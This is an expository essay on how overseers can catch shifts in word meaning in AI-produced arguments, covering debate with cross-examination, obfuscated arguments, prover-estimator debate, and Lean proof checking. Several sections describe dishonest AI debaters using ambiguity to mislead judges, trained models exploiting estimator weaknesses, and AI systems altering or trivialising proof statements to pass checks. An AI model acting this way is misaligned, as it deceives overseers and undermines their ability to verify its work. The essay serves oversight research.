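| No explanation | 18 | 21.17 |
| Counterexamples | 24 | 21.54 |
| Abduction | 21 | 20.81 |

The differences weren't statistically significant. The researchers had wanted 158 participants, and the tasks were so easy that even students without explanations got nearly everything right. So the experiment is weak evidence about whether counterexamples would help with a hard derivation.

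Borgwardt and colleagues also tested whether explanations should depend on what the reader already knows. They analysed results from 95 people who each studied two proofs about invented subjects, such as magical artefacts, opening the steps they wanted to see. Before one of the proofs, each person watched a video that covered the background to about half its steps. This made no significant difference to how many steps they opened, how long they took or how difficult they found the task. In follow-up interviews with seven people who knew some logic, some said they had opened the whole proof because they weren't sure they could rely on the video. An overseer would be sensible to take the same care, since a familiar word like "deleted" is easy to skip.

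None of these experiments used an AI system's derivation, so applying their results to oversight requires some extrapolation. Borgwardt and colleagues recommend pilot studies, harder tasks and supervised sessions. A useful trial for oversight would also need to mix sound derivations with ones that contain a hidden shift in meaning, and count how often overseers wrongly reject the sound ones.

### Asking until no question is left

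So far, someone has had to decide which situations to consider. Attribute exploration, a method from a branch of mathematics called formal concept analysis, replaces this with a systematic series of questions about rules of the form "everything with these attributes also has those". *FCA using the Concept Explorer in 2024* (2024) gives an example from a table of planets, in which every medium-sized planet has a moon and is far from the sun. The software it describes can suggest such rules and prompt the user to say whether they hold for all objects, including those not in the table.

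*Triadic Exploration and Exploration with Multiple Experts* (2021) describes a program that keeps a list of accepted rules and a list of counterexamples. At each step, it picks a rule that fits all the counterexamples so far and doesn't follow from the accepted rules. The expert must confirm the rule or give a counterexample. When no such rules remain, every true rule follows from the accepted ones, and every false rule has a counterexample on the list.

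Suppose the attributes are being out of the index, being unrecoverable and being unable to leak. The officer starts with one example, a current customer's record, which has none of the three. The interview could then go like this:

| Question | Officer's answer |
|---|---|
| Is every record that cannot leak out of the index and unrecoverable? | No. A record on a tape in the vault cannot leak, but we can recover it |
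| Is every record that cannot leak out of the index? | Yes. Somebody could always break into the live system |
| Is every unrecoverable record out of the index and unable to leak? | Yes |
| Is every record that is out of the index unable to leak? | No. There could be a tape in the unlocked storeroom |

These four answers settle every rule about the three attributes. The program doesn't need to ask whether every record out of the index is unrecoverable, because the tape in the vault is already a counterexample to that bridge premise. The officer has to think about the storeroom, because answering the last question means either accepting the rule or finding an exception.

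But this worked because somebody had already separated the two meanings of "deleted". Suppose the attributes were instead "older than a year", "deleted" and "cannot leak". If the officer had confirmed that old records are deleted and that deleted records cannot leak, the program wouldn't ask whether old records can leak, because the answer follows from those rules. That question might have exposed the tape. An overseer could avoid this by also asking for counterexamples to the consequences of accepted rules.

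The method also relies heavily on the expert. *Interactive Collaborative Exploration using Incomplete Contexts* (2019) describes a version in which the expert can answer "unknown" and then say which attributes they are unsure about, but it still assumes that the answers they do give are correct. *Towards Collaborative Conceptual Exploration* (2017) points out that it is impractical to require someone who knows every attribute of every possible object, as the standard method does. It considers how a group of experts could supply incomplete counterexamples. For example, the IT department might know that a tape exists but not whether a thief could reach it, while the security staff know who has keys to the storeroom. But if the two departments used "recoverable" differently, their combined counterexample might describe a record that neither would recognise.

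### When nobody finds a countermodel

The students Neth and Johnson-Laird tested often judged an argument valid because they had looked for a counterexample and failed to find one. An overseer's failed search is weak evidence of validity, since it may have failed only because nobody knew about the tapes. Asking more people helps if they know different things, but three lawyers from the same office would probably miss the same counterexamples. If three people each had a 26% chance of missing a counterexample, and their mistakes were independent, all three would miss it less than 2% of the time.

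A program can sometimes search every possibility and prove that no countermodel exists. But that result applies only to the formal sentences the program was given, and these can use one symbol for two different meanings. So after an unsuccessful search, the overseer should keep a list of the situations they considered and who suggested them. A later reader can use the list to look for situations that were missed, and the overseer can still check the words in the derivation directly.

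### When the situation is far-fetched

Suppose someone suggests that a laboratory might one day reconstruct data from an overwritten disk. The officer might call a record on that disk unrecoverable today and disagree next week, because their everyday use of the word never had to cover such a case, and because people's concepts vary and drift. An answer this unstable is a poor basis for rejecting a derivation.

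It makes sense to begin with situations the company could really be in, and to repeat the question later if a strange one seems to matter. If the answer changes, the officer has learned that the word is vague at that point, and can ask whether the conclusion holds under each precise meaning. Alternatively, the AI system can add a premise that rules the situation out, such as "Nobody will be able to reconstruct overwritten data while these records are sensitive". The officer can ask an engineer whether this is true without deciding what "unrecoverable" means in every imaginable case.

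### A shifted word or a missing belief?

A genuine countermodel shows that the conclusion doesn't follow from the listed premises, but not whether a word has changed meaning or a premise is missing. In the pizza ontology, "topping" had kept its meaning, but the developers had left out something they all believed about cheese and vegetables. Likewise, suppose an AI system argues that a record cannot leak because the only copy is in the vault and no thief can open the vault. The officer might object that an employee could have memorised the customer's address before the tape went in. No word has changed meaning, but the argument needs the further premise that nobody remembers what the record contains.

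To tell the two apart, we can ask the officer what would have to be true to rule out the countermodel. The answer "Nobody remembers the record" adds a fact about employees. The answer "Whatever the log marks as deleted is unrecoverable" is a bridge premise, because it connects two meanings of one word. Some cases will be unclear, but in every case the AI system has to state the missing premise and the officer has to decide whether to accept it.

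The difference matters most for the AI system's other work. If the derivation only left out a belief about employees' memories, adding that belief may be enough to fix it. But if the system has been using "deleted" for records that are only missing from the index, every earlier derivation that used the word could have the same fault, and the officer should test those against the storeroom tape too.

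## Making the arguer commit to one meaning

A countermodel can refute a derivation without anyone finding the word whose meaning changed, but only if somebody thinks of the right situation. Another approach is to fix what each word means before relying on it. The oldest advice of this kind comes from Aristotle, who wrote for contests in which a questioner tried to refute an answerer using the answerer's own admissions. He says the answerer should respond to a question with two meanings by saying yes in one sense and no in the other.

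His reason is that an ambiguous question is several questions. If Callias and Themistocles had the same name, someone who asked whether the man with that name was musical would be asking about two men. Aristotle thinks a plain "yes" would be a mistake even if both men were musical. So if an AI system asks the data protection officer to confirm that every record older than a year has been deleted, the officer shouldn't just say yes. A better answer is that those records are no longer in the index, but the officer doesn't know whether anyone could recover them.

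This advice is harder to follow than it sounds. Aristotle says that people often notice an ambiguity but let it pass because they don't want to seem constantly obstructive. He also advises questioners to argue at length, since it is hard to keep many things in view at once. An overseer usually has more time to think than Aristotle's answerer did, but may face a much longer argument. Aristotle does allow an answerer who missed an ambiguity to add the distinction at the end.

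The distinction needs a different word for each meaning. Suppose two men are called Coriscus, and only one is musical. Aristotle points out that saying "this Coriscus is musical and this Coriscus is not" doesn't help, because "this Coriscus" is as ambiguous as the name alone.

### Doing without the word

In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes a method that doesn't require anyone to list a word's meanings first. He begins with William James's story of a man who walks around a tree while a squirrel moves around the trunk, always facing him from the other side. The man passes to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but he is never behind it. People who agree on these facts can still disagree about whether he "goes round" the squirrel, and Chalmers calls such a dispute verbal.

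Chalmers's test is to ban the word and ask whether the parties can still state a disagreement. Without "go round", the people watching the squirrel have nothing to argue about. But if we ban "murderer" from an argument about a killing, people may still disagree about who used the knife. When the dispute is about what something is, Chalmers suggests giving each side's definition its own subscript. For example, "freedom₁" could be the ability to do what one wants and "freedom₂" the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. The parties can then check whether they disagree about either.

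The officer has the opposite problem, since the officer and the AI system seem to agree. Chalmers notes that agreement can be merely verbal too, and his test is easy to adapt. We ban the word "deleted" and ask each of them to restate the premise "Deleted records cannot leak". If the officer writes "Records nobody can get back cannot leak" and the AI system writes "Records missing from the index cannot leak", they meant different things by "deleted".

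If the replacement words are also ambiguous, Chalmers would ban those too and repeat the test. Eventually there may be no words left to state the disagreement, which Chalmers calls vocabulary exhaustion. For example, if a language's only moral word were "good", banning it would leave people unable to state even a real moral disagreement. He thinks this is rare in English and happens only with words for especially basic concepts. It may be more common between people and AI systems, if a system has concepts that no combination of our words expresses.

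Sometimes we can't drop the word because a law or contract uses it. If the law requires the company to erase a customer's data, the officer can restate "erase" in two ways, but somebody still has to find out which one the law requires.

A more serious limitation is that the method relies on people restating their claims honestly. An arguer who benefits from a claim's two meanings could give whichever restatement is more convenient at the time.

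### True in one sense, useful in another

Researchers at OpenAI encountered this in 2019 while testing debate as a way to supervise AI systems. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe experiments in which people played the AI systems. Two debaters who understood a physics problem argued in front of a judge who didn't, one honestly defending the right answer and the other defending a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

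In early debates, which had few rules, the dishonest debater often dodged questions or pretended not to understand them. The researchers therefore had each debater support a claim with a few subclaims. The debate then moved to one disputed subclaim, and this process repeated until the judge had only a narrow point to decide. But debaters had only 250 characters for each argument, which left plenty of room for ambiguity.

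Suppose the dishonest debater wants to establish a false conclusion Y. The debater argues that X is true and that X implies Y, where X has two readings:

| Reading | Is it true? | Does it imply Y? |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | Yes | No |
| X₂ | No | Yes |

If the opponent challenges X, the debater says that X meant X₁, but if the opponent challenges the step from X to Y, the debater says that X meant X₂. The debate follows only one of these challenges, so the debater never has to defend both X and the step to Y on the same reading. The deleted-records argument has this pattern, with "The record has been deleted" as X and "The record cannot leak" as Y. In a debate, the debater can also wait for the challenge before choosing a meaning.

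One of the physics problems involved an iceberg with a large air bubble in it, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the side. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, because more of the ice is under water. But the ice only takes up space that the bubble used to fill, so the water level doesn't rise. If "the iceberg" includes the air, an increase in its displacement would make the water rise, but its displacement doesn't increase.

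The honest debater could try to explain this, but Barnes and colleagues found that explanations didn't work reliably within the space allowed. Asking the debater to clarify "the iceberg" would still leave other terms ambiguous. "Displacement" might refer to the volume under water or to the effect of the iceberg's weight, and even "weight" had two reasonable meanings. The judge couldn't rule against debaters just for being ambiguous, because honest debaters say ambiguous things too.

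Their example about prime numbers is easier to check. A debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater counts three primes up to 5, which is correct, and adds two "between 5 and 10":

| "Between 5 and 10" | Are there two primes? | Do the two groups add up to the total? |
|---|---|---|
| Includes 5 | Yes, 5 and 7 | No, they count 5 twice |
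| Excludes 5 | No, only 7 | Yes |

### Questioning separate copies

To solve this, Barnes and colleagues proposed cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a claim, somebody saves a copy of the debater as it was at that moment. The opponent can later ask the copy what the claim meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument has since come under attack, so it can't tailor its answer to the attack. The questioning happens outside the main debate, and the judge reads only the answers that a debater quotes.

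Suppose the opponent asks copies of the debater whether "the iceberg" includes the air. If they consistently say no, the opponent attacks the step from the iceberg's displacement to the spilled water. If they consistently say yes, the opponent attacks the claim that the displacement increases. If the debater later contradicts the copies, the opponent can quote both answers to the judge. If the debater refuses to answer, the opponent could quote the refusal as evidence of evasion.

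In the prime-number example, the dishonest debater answers that "between 5 and 10" means greater than 5 and at most 10. The opponent then knows to challenge the claim that there are two such primes, and the judge only has to count them.

An overseer could use the same idea on a derivation, because copying an AI system is easy. The officer could start one copy from the point where the system defended "Deleted records cannot leak" and another from where it defended "Every record older than a year has been deleted", then ask each whether a record on a backup tape counts as deleted. If the first says no and the second says yes, the system has used the word in two senses.

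It may take several attempts to catch an inconsistency. Suppose copies started from the same point independently answer "no" with probability p and "yes" otherwise. The chance that k copies give both answers at least once is

1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.8 and ten copies, this is about 89%. But repeated questions can also make an honest system look bad. If it misstates its meaning 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten copies will do so is about 40%. The rules that Barnes and colleagues suggested let a debater ask about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge, but an overseer should see all ten answers.

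### What cross-examination adds in theory

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. The original theory of debate showed that a judge with limited time could get correct answers to any problem in PSPACE. Barnes and colleagues proved that cross-examination extends this to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose answers may have exponentially long proofs. With cross-examination, the judge no longer needs to be able to read a full description of even one stage of the argument.

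For example, suppose a calculation has 2ⁿ steps, and the computer's memory at any one time is too large to describe to the judge. A debater claims a false result and gives vague descriptions of the memory at the beginning, middle and end. The opponent needs to know whether the mistake is in the first half or the second. Without cross-examination, the vague description of the middle might be compatible with either half, even though no exact state of the memory is compatible with both.

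With cross-examination, the opponent can ask copies of the debater about individual digits in the memory. If the copies have a definite state in mind, their answers show which half of the calculation contains the mistake. The opponent then repeats the process on that half. Forty halvings reduce a calculation with about a trillion steps to a single step, which involves few enough digits for the judge to read. If the debater changes one of those digits to make the step look correct, the opponent can quote a copy's earlier answer.

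This proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, play perfectly, and know what the other knows, including how the other's copies would answer. In a later report, *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano say they had been too optimistic about what the proof would mean for real AI systems. If the debaters' computing power is limited, we can essentially trust only conclusions that they could verify with that power, a much smaller class than NEXP.

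### Trying it with people

Barnes and colleagues couldn't copy their human debaters, so they looked for other ways to hold them to one meaning. In one version, a debater who was surprised by an answer could return to the point where the ambiguous claim first appeared and replay the debate from there, with that answer now binding. This required some good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back.

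Another version used teams of two. If a debater seemed to be adjusting an answer to suit the debate, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part would answer the same question. A member of the other team would then read both answers and guess which one came from the teammate, and a correct guess would win the debate. Barnes and colleagues hadn't tested this version when they described it. A commenter pointed out that a blind guess would be right half the time, so a team with less than an even chance of winning should always make this challenge.

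They reported that cross-examination seemed to help in several practical examples, but didn't give a success rate. They also thought a sufficiently evasive debater might still defeat it, and that training AI systems this way might be unstable. A debater's copies have to agree with each other without being predictable to the opponent. If the opponent is a copy of the same system, anything that helps the debater's copies agree may also help the opponent predict them.

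### Consistent answers in the wrong sense

Cross-examination compares an AI system's answers with each other, not with what the overseer means. If the system always uses "deleted" to mean "removed from the index", its copies will agree no matter how many the officer questions. "Deleted records cannot leak" is false in that sense, so an opponent could challenge it, but the officer has already accepted the sentence and may see no reason to reconsider it.

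The officer needs a question whose answer depends on which meaning is used. "What does 'deleted' mean?" might not be enough, because both sides could accept "permanently removed from the system". "Is a record on a backup tape deleted?" would work. The officer should write down an answer before seeing the system's. Matching answers rule out only one difference in meaning. A system that counted a record as deleted whenever its fragments were on different disks would still agree with the officer about tapes, and it might not occur to anyone to ask about disks.

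In Barnes and Christiano's later experiments, the physics problems were sometimes ambiguous, so debaters could ask a "question-definer" what the wording meant. This person saw neither the debate nor the answer to the problem. An overseer could ask a colleague to play a similar role for accepted premises. The colleague should know what the company meant by "deleted" when it adopted the policy, and shouldn't have seen the AI system's derivation. Otherwise, the colleague might favor a definition that supports a conclusion everyone hopes is true.

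Some words have no settled meaning for the colleague to report. Two debaters could agree that an animal is genetically a cat but looks and behaves like a dog, and still argue about whether it is a cat. The winner would be whoever got the judge to accept their definition, so the debate would reward skill at manipulating the judge's intuitions. Allowing "It's ambiguous" as an answer wouldn't remove this incentive, because the debaters could also argue about whether the question is ambiguous. Cross-examination wouldn't help either, since both debaters could be consistent.

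This is a good objection to using debate for under-defined questions. The physics experiments don't answer it, because Barnes and colleagues deliberately looked for problems with one clearly right answer, and found that some promising ones were underspecified. But the objection is weaker when an AI system reuses an accepted premise, because the debaters then have to establish what the officer meant when accepting it, not which definition is best. If that meaning doesn't settle the case, the officer should make a new decision before the debate starts, as the pharmacist could with "rare", so that the debaters can't win by changing the officer's mind about a word.

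### When no word has shifted

An AI system could use every word as the overseer does and still mislead. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument that both debaters know is wrong, although neither can find the mistake. They call this an obfuscated argument.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a very large number used as a challenge in cryptography. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, but they don't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater can pick a number X and argue that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, so it has no prime factors. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could reliably identify a false one could also factor the number, which is far too hard. Cross-examination doesn't help, because "prime", "factor", "above" and "below" mean the same thing throughout.

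The same trick works for any false claim F. The debater picks some claim A that is about as likely to be true as false, and argues for F from two premises:

A and A → F.

Since F is false, exactly one of the premises "A" and "if A, then F" is false. If A is true, the second premise is false, and otherwise the first is. The debater can split each premise into two more in a similar way, and there will still be exactly one false claim in total. After 20 rounds there are more than a million claims, and someone who checks one at random will almost certainly find it true.

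Barnes and Christiano doubted that the RSA example would fool a judge, because the judge might realise that finding factors is much harder than testing for primes. But as far as they could tell, every physics problem they were studying allowed obfuscated arguments that looked like honest ones.

Stating a bridge premise can fix an equivocation, but clearer wording doesn't fix an obfuscated argument. The overseer is safer if a derivation uses only premises accepted beforehand, because the AI system then can't hide a false premise among a million new ones. A program can check the formal steps, even in a long derivation. The risk returns when the AI system adds many premises of its own, and the overseer then has the least time to check what each word means.

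### Prover-estimator debate

A newer form of debate tries to deal with obfuscated arguments by not requiring anyone to find the mistake. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the two AI systems different jobs:

1. The prover breaks a claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover chooses a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
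4. They repeat the process with that subclaim, until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

The prover earns a reward for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors. Suppose it gives ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither system can tell which. The estimator can assign each a 10% chance of being false. The prover can't identify a probability that is badly wrong, so it gains very little from the obfuscation.

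Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win, and that an estimator can on average hold off a dishonest one without using vastly more computing power. Three of the co-authors found and corrected an error in an earlier version of the main theorem. The guarantee for honest provers requires the argument to be stable. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the main conclusion changes must be at most ρε, for some ρ that isn't too large. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, it would take many faulty studies to overturn the majority, and ρ is 4.

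Derivations do worse by this measure. If a conclusion needs all q of its premises, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as qε, so ρ equals q. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρᵈ, where d is the number of rounds. For a derivation this is qᵈ, no better than choosing subclaims at random in the older kind of debate. The new protocol is therefore better suited to conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence.

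The proof also assumes that every subclaim has a correct yes-or-no answer and that human judgement gives a fixed answer to each simple question. These assumptions exclude sentences that are true in one sense and false in another. The protocol does limit the prover's freedom a little, because in the last round the prover must answer without seeing the rest of the debate, much as a copy does in cross-examination. But nothing in the protocol checks that a word means the same thing in two subclaims.

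Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, recognise this gap. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use, and theirs is for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. They note that a debater might define one term differently in different subclaims, making an invalid argument appear valid. They say cross-examination avoids this but prover-estimator debate doesn't, and they list this weakness as an open problem.

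The deleted-records argument shows how this could happen. The prover offers the two premises as separate subclaims and explains "deleted" differently in each. Both subclaims are true as explained, so the estimator rightly gives each a high probability, and a person who judges either one separately will agree. Even judging every subclaim in the debate wouldn't reveal the mistake if nobody compared the two explanations.

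Buhl and colleagues exclude questions that involve value judgements, which should keep out many under-defined words. But their case also requires human judgement to be free of large systematic errors, which they expect to be one of the hardest parts to establish. For example, if judges reading a log consistently took "deleted" to mean "unrecoverable", training would reward the AI system for making the same mistake. They conclude that their overall argument isn't very strong with current techniques.

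In the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a shorter account, Barnes praised the technical work but said it didn't solve her original examples of obfuscated arguments. Those examples were difficult because the honest and obfuscated arguments looked the same, and a protocol that rejects both is safe but loses the honest ones. Irving added that the estimator has to know what the prover knows, since a much stronger prover could hide things from it. Cross-examination also requires the opponent to know what the arguer knows, because an opponent that has never heard of backup tapes won't ask about them.

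Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, ran the first complete test of training AI systems with this protocol. They trained two copies of a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on questions about long passages, and used larger models in place of the human judge. The trained models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative strategies instead of arguing truthfully. Guan and Hou argue that the model's size isn't the only reason and that ordinary training may not find the honest strategies the theory describes. They may be right, but the model was tiny by current standards, and the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability before training, so the experiment is weak evidence about how a much stronger model would do.

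Buhl and colleagues hope someone will combine prover-estimator debate with cross-examination. A simple way to start would be to question copies of the prover about any important word that appears in more than one subclaim, before letting those subclaims jointly support a conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate for less exact ones.

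## Machine-checked proofs and the meaning of the statement proved

A machine-checked proof can remove equivocation from a mathematical derivation. A person or an AI system writes the proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant checks every step. Lean, a widely used proof assistant, has a large library of definitions and theorems called Mathlib. Its small core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if each step follows by the rules of Lean's logic.

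### One definition for each symbol

Consider this argument about sets of whole numbers:

- If a set has density d, the numbers outside it have density 1 − d.
- The integers that start with the digit 1 have density 5/9.
- Therefore, the integers that start with another digit have density 4/9.

As in Erdős problem 741, "density" has more than one meaning here. The first premise is true of natural density, but the second is true only of upper density. The conclusion is false under either meaning. The proportion of integers that start with another digit swings between about 4/9 and 8/9, so these integers have no natural density, and their upper density is 8/9.

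In Lean, natural density and upper density need separate definitions with separate names. The first premise becomes a theorem about sets that have a natural density, and applying it to a particular set requires a proof that the set has one. A proof about the set's upper density doesn't meet this requirement, so Lean rejects the step. The writer could try adding a premise that upper density always equals natural density, but would have to prove it, and it is false.

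Lean lets one symbol stand for several operations, as mathematicians do on paper. A plus sign may add numbers in one line and matrices in the next. But Lean works out which operation each plus sign refers to before the kernel checks the proof, so the kernel checks only a version in which each operation is specified.

Even when a proof has been machine-checked, the reader may understand the statement differently. When Lean subtracts 3 from 2 as natural numbers, for example, the answer is 0, because −1 isn't a natural number. A theorem about a − b can therefore have a correct proof and still mislead someone who expects ordinary subtraction. This would be a meaning shift without an equivocation, since the proof uses the minus sign in one sense throughout.

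The whole statement can also differ from the one people had in mind. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, give an example based on the extreme value theorem, which states that a continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum. On the number line, a compact set is one that is closed and bounded, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with its endpoints. For a continuous function f on a non-empty compact set K, the theorem is

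∃x ∈ K ∀y ∈ K: f(y) ≤ f(x),

which means that some x in K gives a value at least as large as every other. Now swap the first two parts:

∀y ∈ K ∃x ∈ K: f(y) ≤ f(x).

The statement "for each y there is some x with f(x) ≥ f(y)" is true of every function f, because we can choose x = y. Lean would accept a very short proof of it, and a careless reader might think this proved the extreme value theorem.

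### What theorem is it?

Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, imagines someone who hands you computer files and tells you that they prove Fermat's last theorem. He splits the problem of whether to believe this into two questions. The first, "Is it a theorem?", is formal, and a machine can answer it. The second, "What theorem is it?", is the informal question of whether the formal statement means what people say it means. Pollack argues that no machine can answer the second question, because the claimed meaning isn't formal. A language model can now assess whether the statement and the claimed meaning match, but its assessment doesn't prove that they do.

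Understanding what a machine-checked proof has proved requires much less reading than following the proof. Pollack pointed out that you need to read only the assumptions, the formal statement and the definitions it uses, including the definitions behind those definitions. He thought this was no harder than working out what an ordinary paper claims to have proved.

You also have to trust what you see on the screen, because the kernel checks a statement in an internal form and another part of the software prints the text people read. Pollack warned that we can't believe a checker's results unless we understand how the two are related. He therefore wanted every checker to have an official notation that is simple to read and print.

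Wiedijk (2012), in *Pollack-inconsistency*, examined HOL Light, Isabelle and other proof assistants for Pollack-consistency. As Kubota explains in a message to a mailing list, a system is Pollack-consistent if it can correctly read back the formulas it printed. The test matters because a system that prints two different formulas identically leaves the reader unable to tell which one it proved. But a system that swapped "true" and "false" both when printing and when reading would pass the test and still mislead its readers. Cross-examination has the same weakness, since an AI system that always uses a word in the wrong sense gives consistent answers.

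### Seven hundred Erdős problems

A Google DeepMind study suggests how often a correct proof can fail to address the intended problem. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran an AI agent called Aletheia from 2 to 9 December 2025 on the 700 problems then marked open on mathematician Thomas Bloom's Erdős problems website. The agent wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, not in Lean. Its own checker, which also worked in prose, passed 212 of the answers as possibly correct.

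Mathematicians then graded these answers. They set aside 12 as ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended, and reached a verdict on the other 200:

| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not for the intended problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

So 63 answers were technically correct, and nearly four fifths of those solved the wrong problem.

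The most common reason was that a technical term had more than one valid meaning. Bloom's website explains which definitions it uses, but nobody had given the agent those explanations. One of the terms was "convolution", a way of combining two functions f and g. The additive convolution at n is the sum of f(a)g(b) over all pairs with a + b = n, while the Dirichlet convolution is the sum over pairs with ab = n. If f and g are always 1 and we use only positive integers, the additive convolution at 6 is 5 and the Dirichlet convolution is 4. A proof about one may therefore fail to answer a question about the other.

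In other cases the problem statement itself was wrong, because of a copying error or omission on the website or in Erdős's own papers. These errors often but not always made the problem trivial.

Of the 13 answers that addressed the intended problem, five seemed to be new, and three of those settled only part of a problem. The other eight problems already had solutions in the literature, which the agent had cited in five cases and apparently rediscovered in three. Feng and colleagues, who had at one point counted nine new solutions, spent more time checking whether answers were already known and addressed the intended problem than on anything else.

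AI systems have become much better at mathematics since then, so a repeat of the study would probably find far fewer flawed proofs. It is less clear that the 50 misdirected answers would disappear, because mathematical skill alone isn't enough to tell which of two sensible questions someone meant. Giving the agent the website's definitions should still prevent many of these answers, and a stronger system might notice that a problem posed by a famous mathematician was suspiciously easy.

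Because none of these proofs was in Lean, the study is only indirect evidence about formal proofs. A proof assistant would have caught the flawed steps in the 137 bad answers. But it would have accepted correct proofs of the 50 misread problems if someone had translated those problems into Lean as the agent understood them. Feng and colleagues likewise conclude that formal verification can't solve this difficulty. It might still help a little, because whoever writes "convolution" in Lean has to choose one definition, which others can see.

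### Problem 75

One misdirected answer was hard to detect because the website had copied the problem correctly. Problem 75 is about graphs, which consist of points called vertices and edges that join some of them. A graph's chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to colour its vertices so that no edge joins two of the same colour. Erdős asked whether a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, can have only sparse finite parts. Sparse here means that for every ε > 0, once n is large enough, any n of the graph's vertices include more than n^(1−ε) with no edges between them.

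Aletheia answered yes and correctly derived this from a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. But Feng and colleagues learned from outside experts that the question on the website wasn't the intended one. The website had copied it from a 1995 paper in which Erdős misstated his own problem. He had stated it correctly in two other papers.

A stronger version of the problem, which asks for a fixed fraction of the n vertices instead of n^(1−ε), makes it easiest to see what was missing. Another of Google's models answered this version with a graph whose vertices are the pairs (x, y) with x < y from a very large ordered set, and whose edges join (x, y) to (y, z). Given any n of these pairs, we toss a coin for each element that occurs in them to decide whether to select it, then keep the pairs whose first element is selected and whose second isn't. No edge joins two of the kept pairs,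 because their shared element would have to be both selected and not selected. Each pair has a 1/4 chance of being kept, so some outcome of the coin tosses keeps at least n/4 pairs.

The model's proof also had an invalid step, which people repaired by assuming the continuum hypothesis, a principle about the sizes of infinite sets. The repaired proof shows that a graph of this kind has chromatic number ℵ₁. But the question Erdős intended also requires the graph to have only ℵ₁ vertices, and this one has 2 to the power of ℵ₁, a larger infinity, so the construction doesn't answer it.

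Someone who checked the website against the 1995 paper would have found a perfect match. Finding the mistake required knowledge of the other papers or of the subject. Tracing a premise to its source may therefore not settle its meaning, because the author may have written something they didn't mean.

### Problem 124

Similar trouble arose with a formal proof. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a discussion on the Lean community's chat site, Nguyễn (2025) reported that Harmonic's AI system Aristotle had proved Erdős problem 124 in Lean by itself. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that before everyone got excited, somebody who knew the Erdős problems should confirm that the formal statement was right.

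A few hours into the discussion, Bloom confirmed that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked the question in at least one source. But Erdős had asked two versions, and the AI system had solved the easier one. The original paper contained the harder one, and the proof appeared to show nothing about it. Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, explained that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis. Without it, the problem follows from Brown's criterion, a known test for whether sums of distinct terms of a sequence give every positive integer.

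It isn't certain that Erdős meant the harder version. Bloom suggested that Erdős might have known the easy solution and miswritten the problem later, but called this pure speculation. Bloom also saw weak evidence against it, since Erdős and his co-authors hadn't mentioned the easy solution in their original paper. Boris Alexeev, who had run the AI system on the problem, believed that the formal statement was faithful to the conjecture on the website, or slightly stronger. He seems to have been right, and the proof was valid. But someone who heard that AI had solved "problem 124" might have assumed that this settled the harder version, which nobody had proved.

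### Keeping the statement fixed

An AI system that submits a formal proof might also change the statement or one of its definitions, by accident or to make its task easier. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones and groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones. For high-risk cases, it recommends Comparator, a program Lean's developers wrote for competitions between AI systems.

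The person who wants a proof first writes a trusted file that contains the statement and any definitions it needs. The AI system then submits the same theorem with a proof. According to Lean's *Comparator*, the program accepts the submission only if

- it proves exactly the statement in the trusted file,
- everything the statement depends on has the same definition in both files,
- it assumes no axioms other than those that the person has permitted, and
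- the Lean kernel accepts the proof.

A submission that alters a definition therefore fails. Comparator also runs the submission in isolation, so the submission can't interfere with the check. A user can have a second, independently written kernel check the proof as well, so that an invalid proof passes only if both kernels make the same mistake.

This goes further than asking the arguer what a word means, because the arguer can no longer decide the meaning. The AI system can introduce new definitions inside its proof, but they can't change what the statement means.

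Comparator can't check whether the trusted file contains the right statement. The Lean Language Reference lists the correctness of that statement among the assumptions that remain after the strictest check, along with the soundness of Lean's logic and the safety of the isolation. If someone puts the easier version of problem 124 in the trusted file, Comparator will accept a proof of that version.

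Another gap arises when the person leaves a definition blank for the AI system to fill in. Suppose the trusted file asks for a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The person hopes to receive "true" or "false", with a proof, but the AI system could fill the blank with the hypothesis itself and prove that it is equivalent to itself. Comparator would accept this. Lean's developers therefore advise having a separate checker, possibly a person, review every answer of this kind.

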